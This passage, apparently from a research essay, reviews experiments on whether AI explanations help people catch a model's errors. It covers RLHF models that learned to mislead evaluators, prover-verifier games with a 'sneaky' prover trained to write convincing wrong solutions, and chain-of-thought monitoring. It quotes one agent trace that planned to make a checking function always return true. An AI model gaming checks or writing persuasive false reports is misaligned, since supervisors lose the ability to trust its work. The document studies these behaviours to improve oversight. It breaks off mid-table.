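DCNet's probabilities were informative because it tended to spread them over several options when it was likely to be wrong. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 gave its answer a probability close to 100% whether or not the answer was right, so readers could learn very little from its probabilities.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how a simple rule would have scored on the puzzles. The rule accepts the model's answer when the two highest probabilities are far apart, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. It would have scored 69.5%, more than any group of people. But the researchers applied it to decisions they had already collected, and nobody has yet used it on new puzzles.

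An earlier version of the paper described a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations win people's confidence without improving their decisions and sometimes make those decisions worse. It also presented the rule as the most accurate approach to the puzzles. The revised paper drops the paradox, reports no significant difference between the puzzle groups, and treats the rule as a benchmark. These milder claims fit the data better, because the explanations made no significant difference on the puzzles but a large one on the LSAT.

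### Accepting right and wrong answers alike

A larger experiment found that explanations increased overreliance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult questions with one correct answer. For each question, participants could consult a response attributed to a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared these responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, varying whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it included links to sources.

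People relied more on Theta when it gave an explanation, whether its answer was right or wrong. Sources worked better because they reduced reliance on wrong answers. They also increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did. People given an explanation, sources or both were also more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which is one of the easiest ways for a supervisor to find an error.

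Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. To give an invented example, a response might list two years in which Tokyo hosted the Olympics and then say that it had hosted only once. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and they also took contradictions as a warning.

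Clear wording could help readers notice contradictions that point to an error, because they have to understand both statements to see that they conflict. But this only works if the model leaves the contradiction in its explanation. If the model removes it without correcting the answer, the error becomes harder to find even though the explanation is easier to follow.

### Persuasive explanations

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether it matters how persuasively an explanation is written. Their 320 participants judged either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. They saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some participants got no explanation. The rest got one written in a neutral,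 persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but they did affect how often people followed the prediction. Neutral explanations produced the clearest increase. Reliance levelled off or fell when the style was extreme, although the researchers had expected it to keep rising with persuasiveness. Participants also took longest to decide with the extreme explanations, perhaps because they found the exaggerated language suspicious.

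The researchers found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. They hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The increase occurred even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which supervisors rarely find out so quickly.

Explanations may also sway people with relevant expertise. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane et al., 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators, some of them experts in the subject, made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 proposals for a real innovation competition. The evaluators worked alone, with AI recommendations, or with AI recommendations and written reasons. Both kinds of AI help led to better decisions than working alone. Adding reasons made evaluators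 follow the recommendations more often but didn't further improve their decisions.

### How accuracy can rise while oversight gets worse

How well accuracy hides this problem depends on how often the model is right. Suppose people only have to judge whether an answer is correct. The model is right in a share *p* of cases, and explanations raise acceptance of right answers by *a* points and of wrong answers by *b* points. Then

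change in accuracy = *p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*

If explanations make readers 10 percentage points more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers, and the model is right 80% of the time, readers' accuracy improves by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. If the model is right half the time, their accuracy doesn't change. In both cases, the explanations have the same effect on readers, who miss more of the model's errors.

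This makes it hard to compare experiments that use different error rates. It also means that, as models improve, explanations that merely encourage agreement will look better in tests that report only accuracy. Errors will be rarer, but a supervisor will be less likely to catch each one.

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 136 people read eight short passages, each with a question and an answer supposedly from an AI. Half the answers were wrong. Participants accepted 95% of the right answers but noticed only 52% of the wrong ones.

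Some participants saw no explanation, and others saw one of several kinds, including ChatGPT's reasons and highlighted words. No kind led to significantly better judgements than having no explanation. People who saw ChatGPT's reasons judged 67.5% of the answers correctly, compared with 72.5% for a similar group without any. The difference is six judgements out of 120, which could easily be chance.

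Participants who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations did worse. Pafla and colleagues point out that distrust was bound to help in an experiment where half the answers were wrong. With a more reliable model, the distrustful participants might have done worse than the trusting ones. But the result shows that readers can be satisfied with explanations that don't help them.

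### When someone wants the reader to be wrong

Unlike the experiments so far, Fan, Zhang and Yuan's *When AI Persuades* (2026) tested explanations designed to make people believe wrong answers. The researchers showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an answer and an explanation. Ten answers were right and had honest explanations, while thirty were wrong and had explanations that presented them as right. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

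| Average trust | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reader relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Reader relied on their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social science and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |

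In about 65% of cases, readers said their rating depended mainly on the explanation. In those cases, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. When they relied on what they already knew, they trusted right answers much more than wrong ones. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

The first row of the table understates how well readers could spot errors, because a reader who spots one by knowing the subject will probably say she relied on her own knowledge, and so won't be counted in that row. Across all the questions, people rated right answers about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones, a small but real difference.

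Readers tended to put the most trust in explanations that had a neutral tone and included statistics or citations. They usually put less trust in flattery and emotional language. This complicates the advice to write plainly, because a supervisor would ask for the same neutral tone in an honest report. She can't tell an honest explanation from a misleading one by its tone, so she has to check the statistics and citations.

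Fan and colleagues measured trust, not decisions. They also showed every participant an explanation for every answer, so their experiment can't show whether people would have trusted the wrong answers less without explanations. Danry and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing this in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models*. In that experiment, deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations or a bare verdict did. Deceptive explanations were less persuasive when their reasons didn't logically support the conclusion, which suggests that readers notice at least some kinds of bad reasoning.

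### Why ease can mislead

Readers may also trust an explanation because it is easy to read. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that either stood out from the background or blended into it. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read. The colour had no bearing on whether the statement was true, so they must have partly mistaken ease of reading for evidence.

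Wording can have a similar effect. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in *Birds of a Feather Conjoin Flawlessly (?)*, found that people thought the saying "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" more accurate than a version ending in "unmasks", which means the same but doesn't rhyme. The advantage shrank when the researchers told people to separate the claim from its wording.

These were single sentences that most people couldn't check. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy*, Scharrer and colleagues (2017) gave people without scientific training longer texts, which were articles written either for the public or for experts. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own judgement of them, and felt less need for an expert's advice.

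Readers are partly right to trust a clear explanation more. A person who has understood an argument has more reason to accept it than one who couldn't follow it, and popular science articles are often right. But understanding a text feels much like knowing the subject. A manager who reads a simple report on the online shop's refund function may feel able to approve the function herself, when she would have passed a confusing report to a programmer. If the report doesn't mention that a test was disabled, she will probably miss the problem, though the programmer might have noticed it.

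Longer explanations can also make people too confident. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with how often the answers were right. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect how sure the model was, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

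Spelling everything out has a possible drawback. The extra words in the plainer refund report help a supervisor, but if she becomes more confident, part of the reason could be the length alone.

### Would harder text make people more careful?

Making text harder to read, so that people are less careless, doesn't seem to improve their reasoning. In a well-known 2007 experiment, students made fewer mistakes on trick questions when the font was hard to read. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer et al., 2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no overall effect on the number of correct answers, though people took slightly longer to answer in the difficult font.

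So there's no good case for writing obscure reports to keep supervisors alert. Obscure wording differs from a difficult font, but it seems even less likely to help, because it also hides the content the reader needs to check. The failed replications don't cast doubt on the separate finding that people judge easily read statements to be truer.

### Does it matter whether the reader can check?

Explanations may help when the reader can check each step and do harm when she can't, which would reconcile these results. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) similarly argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer.

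Here is an invented argument of the kind that appears in logic questions:

- "Everyone who approved the release had read the report. Dana had read the report. So Dana approved the release."

A reader can find the mistake without knowing anything about Dana. Someone could have read the report without approving the release, so the conclusion doesn't follow. If a model gave the flawed argument as its reason, the explanation would expose the error.

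One student in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues was 17 years old, had never failed a class, studied for five to ten hours a week and had missed two lessons. A model can predict that he will pass and give his regular study as the reason. Every fact in that explanation may be correct and the prediction still wrong, because the facts don't determine whether he passes. Readers can't detect such an error by reading the explanation closely.

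| Experiment | Can a reader check the explanation by reading it? | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT questions, Cohen and colleagues | Mostly, because the question contains the premises | More right answers accepted, more errors corrected |
| Visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues | With difficulty, by matching the words to the shapes | No significant difference |
| Difficult questions, Kim and colleagues | Often not, without outside sources | More right and wrong answers accepted |
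| Income and exam results, Marusich and colleagues | No, because the facts don't settle the outcome | Accuracy unchanged, more predictions followed |
| Questions about a passage, Pafla and colleagues | Yes, against the passage | No significant difference |

This pattern mostly fits the evidence. Sources also fit it, since they let readers check claims that the explanation only asserts. The table from Fan and colleagues partly fits. In mathematics and logic, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones. In medicine, they trusted wrong answers more than right ones. But they were also good at spotting wrong answers in history, where readers usually can't test a claim by reasoning, perhaps because they already knew some history.

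Explanations didn't help participants with the questions about a passage, even though participants had the passage in front of them and could check every explanation. This is probably because they could have checked the answers just as easily without an explanation. An explanation is most useful when checking it takes less effort than solving the problem. That is often the case for logic questions, where the right argument is easier to follow than to find, but seldom for questions whose answer is in a short passage.

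### Another account of the LSAT result

In the earlier version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues explained the gap between the two tasks differently. They said the puzzles are visual, so a reader has to use working memory to translate a written explanation back into shapes and positions, whereas the LSAT questions are verbal, so the explanation is already in the same form as the problem.

This probably explains part of the difference. It overlaps with the idea about checking, because steps are harder to check when the reader has to translate words into shapes. But it can't explain the other experiments. Kim and colleagues' difficult questions were also verbal, and explanations still increased reliance on wrong answers. The reader's ability to check seems to matter more than the use of words in the task.

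Other experiments with LSAT questions have been less encouraging. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Cohen and colleagues reused the expert explanations from that study. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) found that a model's responses improved people's accuracy on such questions by about 10%. But when half of the model's answers were wrong, people who had its help scored slightly lower than the model did alone. So even on questions that readers can check, an explanation doesn't reliably help them find the errors.

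The other LSAT experiments used older models or explanations written by people, and newer models may set out their steps more clearly. The 72.5% result may also have been partly luck, since it comes from only 20 readers and ten questions. Repeating the experiment with more readers and questions would be more useful than running another one on a new task.

A single explanation usually gives only the reasons for an answer, so another way to help readers check it is to show them the case against it. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The models could quote from the story, and a program showed the judges which quotations were genuine. Each model also had a reason to point out the other's mistakes. The judges chose the right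 answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw no arguments.

### Applying this to an agent's report

An agent's report contains some claims that are easy to check and others that are hard to check. A supervisor can easily check "All 40 tests passed" if the report includes the command that runs the tests or a link to their results. "The currency test is probably unreliable" is much harder to check, because she would have to investigate why the test failed. If the experiments are a guide, a fluent reason for the second claim is more likely to persuade her than to help her judge whether it is true.

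She would therefore gain more from a link to the test results than from a paragraph about why the code is correct. But the link only helps if she opens it, and in an earlier study of AI search that Kim and colleagues describe, people rarely clicked on the sources. To make checking easier, a report could follow the claim with the line from the test results that shows how many tests passed, failed and didn't run. The line should come directly from the test program, because an agent can make a mistake when it copies a number.

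None of these experiments used agents' reports. The participants had no stake in the questions beyond a small payment, and most knew little about the subject. A programmer who will have to repair the shop if refunds fail has more reason to be careful, though she may have thirty other reports to read that day.

### The experiments rarely vary clarity

These experiments mostly compare having an explanation with not having one, rather than a clear explanation with an obscure one. Marusich and colleagues checked that their explanations had similar lengths and reading levels, so that neither could account for the results. Fan and colleagues varied tone, evidence and type of reasoning, but didn't compare plain wording with dense wording. Neither experiment shows that simpler wording makes people miss more errors.

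One comparison among the LSAT groups comes closest to testing clarity. Readers rated the model's explanations clearer than the experts' (4.40 against 3.70 out of 5). With the model's explanations, they also accepted more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones (47.5% against 36.2%). These results are consistent with clarity helping readers check answers. But the two sets of explanations also differed in content, and readers may have rated an explanation as clear because it helped them find the answer.

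A direct test would vary the clarity of an explanation while keeping its content the same. Researchers could take a set of wrong answers and write a clear and a dense version of the faulty reasoning behind each one, with the same flaw in the same place. They would do the same for right answers with sound reasoning. If the clear versions led readers to reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, clarity would have made the readers better judges. If readers accepted more of both, clarity would only have made the model more persuasive.

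## Can models be trained to write explanations that people can check?

The experiments on readers used the model's explanations as they were. Developers can also train a model to write different ones. The simplest method would be to reward the model whenever a reader approves its answer. But a reader with limited time approves some wrong answers, so the model may learn to win approval without being right more often.

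### Rewarding what readers approve

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict people's ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch.

In the reading task, a small model (Llama-2-7B) chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, another small model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. The students could run the programs and write their own tests.

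The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on ratings of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other on data from a website where users compare chatbots. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest official tests. This imitated the students, who in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

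| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training, but people accepted many more of the wrong ones. The students spent slightly longer checking the model's programs after training than those it wrote before training (558 seconds versus 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

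The trained reading model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less, which removed one of the warning signs that readers use. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, with fewer of the small named functions that make code easier to follow. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, and evaluators found its fault easily because the code was more clearly structured.

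Wen and colleagues also trained models to give correct answers rather than to satisfy a stand-in for human approval. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

### A later test on a newer model

Three other researchers examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the training program had cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of its usual length. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

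The programming task had a similar fault. The training setup truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. That limit alone may have encouraged dense code.

The researchers repeated the reading experiment with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can process much longer texts. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%, the level expected from guessing. When they withheld the full stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

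This is a serious objection to the size of the original effect. But the researchers repeated only one of the three versions and didn't show the new answers to people, so nobody knows whether readers would have accepted more of the 28% that were still wrong. Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as part of their design, arguing that people who evaluate models don't have full information either.

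These results are best read as showing what can happen when nothing in training separates true answers from false ones, not as evidence that a 24-point increase is typical of RLHF.

### What makes a solution checkable?

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried a different kind of training, in which a smaller model has to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. They took their definition of checkability from the theory of interactive proofs, where a weak verifier questions a powerful prover.

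Let *x* be a problem and π the prover, a model that writes the solution π(*x*). The verifier *v* gives each solution a score from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), and "correct" is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The prover's solutions are checkable if two conditions hold:

- Completeness: for every *x*, correct(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1 and *v*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1
- Soundness: for every *x* and every prover π′ of the same kind, if correct(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0, then *v*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0

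Completeness means that the prover always gives the right answer and the verifier always accepts it. A verifier that accepted everything could satisfy this condition, so the definition also requires soundness, which means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one from a similar model that has learned to fool it.

Because no real pair of models is perfect in either respect, Kirchner and colleagues looked for high rates of each. They judged correctness only by the final answer, so a bad argument that happened to reach the right number counted as correct.

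### The prover-verifier game

Two models play the game's three roles. A large model acts as either the helpful prover or the sneaky prover, depending on its instructions. As the sneaky prover, it is told to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer. A much smaller model is the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

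Each round goes as follows:

1. The verifier trains on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions by earlier provers, and learns to score the right ones higher.
2. The prover gets a separate set of problems. For each one, it takes the helpful or the sneaky role and writes several solutions.
3. The verifier scores the solutions, and a program compares the final answers with the known ones.
4. The helpful prover earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong ones that do.
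5. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions convince the verifier as well as the helpful prover's right ones. The new solutions join the verifier's training material, and both models start again from their original state.

The exact reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for that problem and role. If *s* is the score minus that average, then

reward = *s* if *s* > 0 and the solution suits the role
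reward = −*s* if *s* > 0 and it doesn't suit the role
reward = −1 if *s* ≤ 0

In this invented example, the problem is to find how much a shop keeps if it takes £240 and refunds a quarter of it. The correct answer is £180. The table shows the reward each of four solutions would earn in either role, although in the real game each role produces its own solutions.

| Solution | Answer | Score | *s* | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
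|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: finds a quarter and subtracts it | £180 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| B: gets there after much rambling | £180 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C: says that a quarter of £240 is £40 | £200 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| D: adds the refund instead | £300 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover learns to write like A and the sneaky prover like C. In the next round, the verifier trains on pairs of solutions like B and C. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the first solution is the right one:

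1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0 − 2)) ≈ 0.12

B is the correct solution, but the verifier gives it only a 12% chance of being correct. Training therefore raises the verifier's scores for solutions like B and lowers them for solutions like C. To fool the verifier after that, the sneaky prover needs something more convincing than bad arithmetic.

The solutions in the real experiment changed in this way. In the first round, a sneaky solution contained the false sum 45 + 90 = 110. In a later round, the prover solved a problem about two flatmates sharing the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. It divided 1,150 by 400, got 3.25 instead of 2.875, and rounded up to four gallons instead of three. The rest of the solution was sound, but the error raised each flatmate's share from $75 to $100.

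The helpful prover earns no more for B than for a wrong answer, because the verifier didn't find B convincing. Kirchner and colleagues proved that the game has a stable outcome exactly when completeness and soundness hold, but this reward departs from their proof's assumption that a solution suited to the prover's role always earns more than one that isn't. They also tried a reward closer to that assumption, but it worked worse. The two provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could probably recognise the sneaky one without checking its arithmetic.

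### Results on school mathematics

The experiment used word problems from primary-school mathematics. For comparison, the researchers also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unintelligible. This reward for verified answers did not penalize length, and it produced rambling text, unlike the terse style of coding agents.

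Seventy-five people then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right, without a calculator or scratch paper. Across 15,983 judgements, the researchers found that people were slower and less accurate on the correctness-only prover's solutions the longer it had trained. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on this prover's solutions as on less optimised ones.

With the game, by contrast, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were about as legible as those of the model before training, and it solved substantially more problems, though fewer than the correctness-only prover. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only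 prover.

The main test with people included right and wrong solutions by the helpful prover, but none by the sneaky one. The only human evidence on sneaky solutions comes from a pilot with ten people, who noticed fewer flaws in solutions from later rounds. They judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. The experiment gives good evidence that training can make an honest model's mistakes easier to see. It gives much weaker evidence about whether people could resist a model that was trying to mislead them, which is what soundness requires. The training also produces such a model, because it needs a sneaky prover.

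### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax arose partly because the model used the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and having another turn the first model's working into a readable justification.

In February 2026, Kim and Lee built such a system, which they call a decoupled prover-verifier game. They first train a solver to find right answers and then leave it unchanged. A translator rewrites the solver's working as a proof of the same answer. A sneaky translator gets the right answer so that it can avoid it, and writes convincing proofs of wrong answers. As before, the verifier has to tell right proofs from wrong ones.

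Let *s*(*x*) now be the solver's working and τ(*s*(*x*)) the translation. Kim and Lee's theorem says that the game is in equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

- Same answer: τ(*s*(*x*)) ends with the same answer as *s*(*x*).
- Completeness: if that answer is right, the verifier accepts the translation.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every solution with a wrong answer.

Unlike the earlier definition, this one allows the solver to give a wrong answer, as long as the verifier then rejects the proof. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium.

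Kim and Lee call the first condition "faithfulness", but it concerns only the final answer. The translator could meet it with a new argument for the solver's conclusion, like the loan explanation that cites income instead of the postcode.

The experiments used small, old models: Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator, and Qwen2-1.5B as verifier.

| System | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
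| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The tax almost vanished, but mainly because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The comparison also exaggerates the benefit, because the ordinary prover had no room to think before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be another main cause of its low score.

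It is much less clear that the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and better organised, but didn't test them on people.

The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and in nearly all of those cases the translator wrote a proof of the wrong answer. Ideally, such a proof would make the mistake easy to see, but the reward gives the translator no reason to write one that does. When the answer is wrong, the translator loses 2 points if its proof is less convincing than average. If the proof is more convincing than average, it loses one point for each standard deviation its score is above the mean, which can't exceed about 1.7 points with four attempts at each problem. An unconvincing proof therefore always loses more points than a convincing one, so the reader depends on the verifier to notice the error.

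### Can a small model stand in for a human reader?

These methods use a small model in place of people because paying people to judge every training example would cost too much. The best evidence for this substitution is that the 75 judges found the helpful prover's solutions easier to assess, even though no person took part in the training.

But the verifier had to be the right size. When it had used only a ten-thousandth as much computing power as the prover, training became unstable. One solution from this run repeatedly introduces "useful notations", then answers a question about a father's age with "385 dollars". When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but illegible. Kirchner and colleagues say that better settings might have fixed both problems. Even so, a developer can't know in advance which size best imitates a hurried person.

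A commenter on *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* objects to the whole approach. The commenter expects that training Claude Fable to explain things to Claude Haiku, a smaller model, would do little to help people, because weak models misunderstand in different ways from people who lack context.

The comment offers no data, but the mathematics experiments can't refute it, because a school word problem contains everything the reader needs and so neither the verifier nor the human judges lacked context. An agent's supervisor may be able to follow the reasoning but not have seen the work. A small model that receives the whole transcript has that context but may struggle with the reasoning, so training against it could make the reasoning simpler and still leave invented jargon undefined.

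The verifier also gets thousands of marked examples in every round, so it can learn clues that a human reader wouldn't notice. After the first round, a tiny model could tell helpful from sneaky solutions almost perfectly by their style, but by the last round it did little better than chance.

In one variant of the game, the prover had no roles and simply tried to convince the verifier, a small model. The verifier generally became harder to fool from round to round, but people's judgements didn't improve significantly. These results come from the flawed pilot, so they justify only some doubt.

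A more direct test would be to give the same explanations to small models and to people, and compare which errors each group missed. Kirchner and colleagues' data might already allow this comparison for mathematics. For agents' reports, the test would need some readers who had followed the work and some who hadn't.

### Work without a known right answer

Both games need a program that has the right answer to every training problem. Kirchner and colleagues accept that this limits the method to subjects where someone can supply the answers. They hope that a model will keep writing legibly on other subjects, but they trained on a single collection of problems and didn't test this. They also point out that some judgements are hard to justify in words. People can recognise a face, for example, without being able to explain how.

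A program can confirm some claims in an agent's report but not others. A developer could train honest and sneaky report writers on test results, which a program can confirm. For a guess about why a test failed, the developer may have only readers' approval to reward. The reward model in the reading experiment had the same problem because it never saw the story. That was a flaw in the experiment, but it is the normal situation when a grader can't get at the facts.

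Debate may be a partial solution. Kirchner and colleagues note that Khan and colleagues optimised their debating models only to be persuasive, without using known answers. But the verified quotations gave the judges some facts that the models couldn't invent.

Another option is to rely less on training and let the reader question the model. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person's checks justify accepting a claim, allowing for the person's mistakes. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies. Questions that only ask the model to clarify something don't count as evidence.

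Their example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. Suppose that it must meet 40 requirements and breaks one. An organiser who checks a requirement at random has a 1 in 40 chance of finding the conflict. If she does this 20 times, choosing afresh each time, the chance that she misses it is

(1 − 1/40)^20 ≈ 60%

She may also make mistakes. If she does each of the 20 checks correctly 99% of the time and rejects the schedule if any check fails, she will accept a schedule without conflicts about 82% of the time (0.99^20). With more checks, she would catch more bad schedules but also reject more good ones.

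Some tasks allow much stronger checks. Freivalds' test, a standard check of the product of two large tables of numbers, misses a wrong result at most half the time, so five independent runs all miss it at most once in 32. Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such checks can meet their standard in cases where redoing the whole multiplication with the same effort can't, although they had to assume how tiring each task is for a person.

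The method was tested in simulations, not on people. One model defended an answer to a difficult exam question and another questioned it. Answers that survived without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The theory applies better to a list of tests than to an opinion about why one of them failed, because an opinion has no set of requirements to sample from.

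### Benchmarks for clear writing

*Superhuman Articulacy* proposes a public benchmark that would score models on how clearly they write. The benchmark could build on existing tests of technical summaries and add a detailed scoring rubric, perhaps written by skilled human writers. The post recommends that an independent body run it, because readers might suspect a developer of favoring its own model's style. Developers would then compete on clarity, and companies that sell training data would have an example to follow.

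The post separates clear writing from truthfulness. It argues that if models wrote extremely well, a misleading report would be stronger evidence of dishonesty, because clumsy wording would be a less likely cause. It also acknowledges that training models to write this well might make them more persuasive.

Another commenter objects that a grader using a rubric can't distinguish a clear but unwelcome truth from a clear falsehood that the grader would like to hear. This is true of any rubric that covers only the text. "All 40 tests pass" could earn full marks even if it were false, and a grader who prefers good news might favour it over an honest admission that some tests failed.

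The commenter goes further and says some reports need to stay rough to be safe. This is less convincing, because a rough report can also be false.

A benchmark could avoid the problem by using completed jobs whose outcome is known. Its organisers would show people true and false reports on the same work, then count how many of each kind people accepted. A model would score well only if people accepted its true reports and could easily spot its errors. The 45-second test on school mathematics already measures this, but comparing a few versions of one model took nearly 16,000 human judgements. A developer that wanted a score after every training run would probably replace the people with a small model, and would then need to know whether that model misses the same errors as people do.

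## Can people read a model's chain of thought?

Kirchner and colleagues rewarded their model for writing solutions that a reader could check, but developers don't usually train models to write a chain of thought (also called a reasoning trace) for a human reader. Where researchers can see these traces, they have mostly found them readable, though long and tiring. But some OpenAI models use certain words in ways that readers can't follow. Even a readable trace may leave out what decided the answer.

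### Written on the way to an answer

A model uses its chain of thought to work out an answer, whereas a good explanation picks out what its reader needs and leaves out the dead ends. The model reads back its own text as it writes, so it can store intermediate results there and try several approaches. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* describes training as a search for chains of thought that make a highly rewarded answer more likely, and the reward doesn't depend on how readable they are.

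Such text can still be revealing. In one trace from an OpenAI training run, an agent wrote that a real solution would be "Hard" and that it could "fudge" the task by making a checking function always return true. A final report might well have left this out.

Most users never see the raw chain of thought, because developers often show them only a summary. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) gives two reasons for keeping it private: competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer doesn't. A summary is easier to read, but the reader depends on the summarizer to keep the important parts. Even specialists may need help reading the original. When OpenAI published excerpts from its agents' traces in a report on misaligned activity, it added "plain-language interpretations".

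### Scoring legibility and coverage

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, proposed giving each trace two scores from 0 to 4. Their legibility score measures only whether the user can follow the text without help. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning that the user would need to reach the same answer. A language model does the grading, and its instructions include examples about a right triangle whose short sides are 3 and 4:

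| Chain of thought | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras' theorem and shows every step | 4 | 4 |
| "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5." | 4 | 2 |
| Gives the complete reasoning in German, though the question was in English | 0 | 4 |
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |

Anyone can read "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5", but a supervisor can't check it without working out where the 25 came from.

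The Google DeepMind researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade traces from five models on difficult questions in science, mathematics and abstract puzzles. They included only questions the model had answered correctly, because a confused model tends to write worse traces. They then repeated the grading with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows average scores as percentages of the maximum.

| Model | Legibility (graded by Pro) | Coverage (graded by Pro) | Legibility (graded by Flash) |
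|---|---|---|---|
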